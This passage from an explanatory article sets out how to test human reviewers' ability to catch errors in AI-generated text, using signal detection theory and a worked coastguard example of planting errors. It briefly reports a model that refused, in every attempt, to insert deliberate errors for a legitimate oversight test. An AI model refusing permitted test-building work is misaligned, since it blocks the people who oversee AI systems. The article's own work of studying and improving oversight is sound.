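C catches the most errors but is no better than A at telling right answers from wrong ones. Only D is better at that, yet a test that counted only caught errors would rank D level with A and behind B and C. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that such a test rewards suspicion. They work for an institute that is developing a commercial test of AI skills, but this point follows from the arithmetic.

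By the same reasoning, the 15.8% detection rate alone doesn't show how well the junior clinicians could recognize hallucinations. If they rejected 1% of correct statements, their d′ was about 1.3, so they mostly needed to object more often. If they rejected 16%, their d′ was about 0, so objecting more often would not have helped.

The theory also helps explain the earlier experiment by Irons and colleagues, in which people checked an AI's answers against a whole article, three passages or an AI explanation. Calculated from the detection and false rejection rates, d′ was about 2.0 with the article, 1.9 with passages and 1.8 with explanations. The criterion differed far more, at about 0.4 with the article, 0.1 with passages and 1.1 with explanations. The explanations therefore seem to have lowered detection mainly by making people reluctant to object. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026)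 argues more generally that measures of accuracy and agreement with the AI can miss such shifts in the criterion.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a shift in the opposite direction when AI models did the reviewing. Five models judged restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error, and were given customer reviews that exposed it. The researchers varied the claims in each recommendation about how thoroughly it had been checked. As these claims grew more detailed, error detection stayed above 99%, but the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58% to 96%. Testing this model only on wrong recommendations would have missed these false rejections.

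Berger and colleagues show that a general readiness to accept an AI's advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the user, but can hurt them when the user is more accurate.

### Why people miss rare errors

In visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among pictures of other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

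Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a breast screening service, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same cases in a session where half showed cancer.

Later experiments by Wolfe's group, with simulated baggage x-rays, found that rarity mainly changed the criterion and not d′. People could still tell the difference but needed more evidence before they objected. Part of this shift is rational. Peh and colleagues give a standard formula for the best threshold, which in simplified form is:

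β = (share right / share wrong) × (cost of a needless objection / cost of a missed error)

The reviewer should object when the evidence is at least β times as likely for a wrong item as for a right one. The matching criterion is c = ln(β)/d′.

Suppose d′ is 1.5 and a missed error does ten times as much harm as a needless objection. If 5% of items are wrong, β is 19/10, or 1.9, and the best criterion is about 0.4. The reviewer then catches about 63% of errors. If only 1% are wrong, β rises to 9.9 and the best criterion to about 1.5, so the reviewer catches only 22%. A reviewer could therefore minimize average harm and still miss most of the errors. For a criterion of 0.4 to be best when 1% of items are wrong, a missed error would have to do about 50 times as much harm as a needless objection.

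Some misses happen simply because people respond too quickly. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer, the effect of rarity largely disappeared, because people recognized many of their misses a moment after responding. Someone who reviews text can usually go back too, at least until the document goes out.

### What airports do, and whether it suits text

Airport screeners may work for years without seeing a real bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the x-ray of a real bag. Whether the screener flags the threat or misses it, the software then reveals that it was a test. Screeners see threats more often this way, and their managers get a running record of how many they detect.

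Errors in AI text can be rare enough for the comparison with x-ray screening to be relevant. Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in about 1.5% of the sentences in the clinical notes they audited. But rarity can't be the only reason people miss such errors, because the trainees in Zhou and colleagues' study accepted most of the wrong answers even though half of all the answers were wrong. Checking text also differs from x-ray screening because the evidence against a false sentence is usually in another document, whereas a screener can see all the available evidence in the x-ray.

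*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes human oversight as a signal detection task in which reviewers must have access to the relevant evidence and, separately, be able to notice it. A poor test result may therefore reflect missing files or too little time more than carelessness.

The argument for planting errors to keep text reviewers alert rests mostly on an analogy with x-rays. More frequent errors may also make reviewers reject more correct answers, because the rarity of errors mainly affects how readily reviewers flag an answer, not how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. The argument for planting errors to measure how often reviewers catch them is stronger, because counting hits and misses works the same way for text as for x-rays.

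### How many errors to plant, and which kinds

The coastguard station in the earlier example has audited 200 summaries, of which 180 were right and 20 wrong. To build a test, it can keep the 20 wrong summaries and plant one error in each of 20 right ones, giving 40 wrong summaries and 160 right ones. Ten officers who have not seen the files could review 20 summaries each. At ten minutes per summary, the test would take about 33 hours of staff time, or a little over three hours per officer.

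If the officers catch 24 of the 40 errors, the detection rate is 60%, with an interval from about 45% to 74%. Using only the 20 natural errors would widen the interval to about 39% to 78%. If the officers reject 8 of the 160 correct summaries, the false rejection rate is 5%, with an interval from about 3% to 10%. In the test, 20% of the summaries are wrong, compared with the usual 10%, so the detection rate may be lower in ordinary work.

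The station should not rank officers on these results, because each officer's score is based on only four errors. Among officers who all catch 60% of errors in the long run, 13% would catch all four by chance, and 18% would catch one or none.

The natural errors matter because planted ones can be easier to find, especially for officers who check with another AI. When Peh and colleagues gave a current model a draft with planted errors along with the draft's source, the model corrected every error in every run. It might correct its own mistakes less reliably.

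Planted errors should match the kinds found in the audit, with extra examples of the dangerous ones. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), which tested AI reviewers on scientific papers, gives useful examples of how to alter text. The researchers changed a number ("a 2.25× speed-up" became "a 2.5× speed-up"), strengthened claims beyond the evidence and reversed conclusions. But in that study, the correct version remained elsewhere in the same paper. For a cargo summary, the correct information should be in the file and not in the summary. Otherwise, the test will measure only how attentively officers read the summary. The station should also plant omissions by deleting a fact needed for the decision.

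The planted errors should range from subtle to blatant, because a test with only blatant errors would overstate how well reviewers catch errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), almost every AI system caught a larger share of blatant errors than subtle ones, and three of the stronger systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtlest.

A person or a simple program should insert the errors, and a second person should check each one. Peh and colleagues first told their model to state a falsehood about the materials, but it refused in all five attempts and sometimes explained why, which revealed the error. They now use a program to insert errors after the model has written its draft. They also recommend including true but surprising statements, so reviewers can't score well by rejecting everything that looks odd.

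Officers should also have to point to the error. Otherwise, someone who rejects a summary for the wrong reason gets credit for catching the error. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), each altered text contained exactly one intended error, and participants had to locate it before choosing its type from a list. For omissions, officers can name the missing fact and the page it appears on.

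### How to keep planted errors out of real decisions

A false sentence planted in a summary can end up in another document, whereas a false threat image disappears from the screen. The safest test therefore uses closed cases in a separate copy of the system that can't send messages or change records. Staff should know that these tests take place, but not which summaries contain errors.

One person keeps a register of every planted error, with the original wording and the location of each copy. After the test, that person deletes the test copies, and a colleague checks each deletion against the register. If they can't locate a copy, nobody should reuse material from the test until someone finds it.

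Testing in the live queue is more realistic but riskier. The station could use a fictitious ship with its own file and have the software reveal the test as soon as the officer decides, before anyone else can act. Testers should never plant an error in a real ship's file or a real patient's record.

### Results that should change the work

The station should decide what result it needs before the test begins. If 10% of summaries are wrong and it can accept errors getting through in 2% of all summaries, officers must catch 80% of the wrong ones. A fuller calculation would include how often a caught error leads to the right decision. With 40 errors, the 95% intervals give these limits:

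| Errors caught | What the interval shows | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 27 or fewer | Detection is below 80% | Change the workflow |
| 28 to 36 | Detection could be above or below 80% | Test more errors, and add checks for dangerous ones meanwhile |
| 37 or more | Detection is above 80% | Keep the workflow and repeat the test after major changes |

Dangerous errors need their own standard, because a good overall score can hide a weakness like the one with abbreviations. If the test includes ten omissions of dangerous goods and officers catch them all, the station can be 95% confident only that officers catch more than 74% of such omissions. To show with the same confidence that they catch more than 90%, officers would have to catch 29 out of 29.

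These results can help the station choose what to change. A low d′ suggests that officers lack the evidence, time or knowledge to tell correct summaries from wrong ones, so they may need links to the relevant pages or fewer summaries per shift. If d′ is good but c is high, officers may suspect errors without acting on them. A quick way to query a summary, such as asking a colleague to look at the file for five minutes, would let them object sooner without sending an inspection team. If c is too low, the same check can prevent needless inspections.

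When officers miss one kind of error far more often than others, a fix for that kind of error will probably help more than a general reminder to be careful. For abbreviations, the software could show the original letters beside each expansion. For omissions, officers could use the list of required contents described earlier. The station should then repeat the test with new errors, because officers may remember the old ones.
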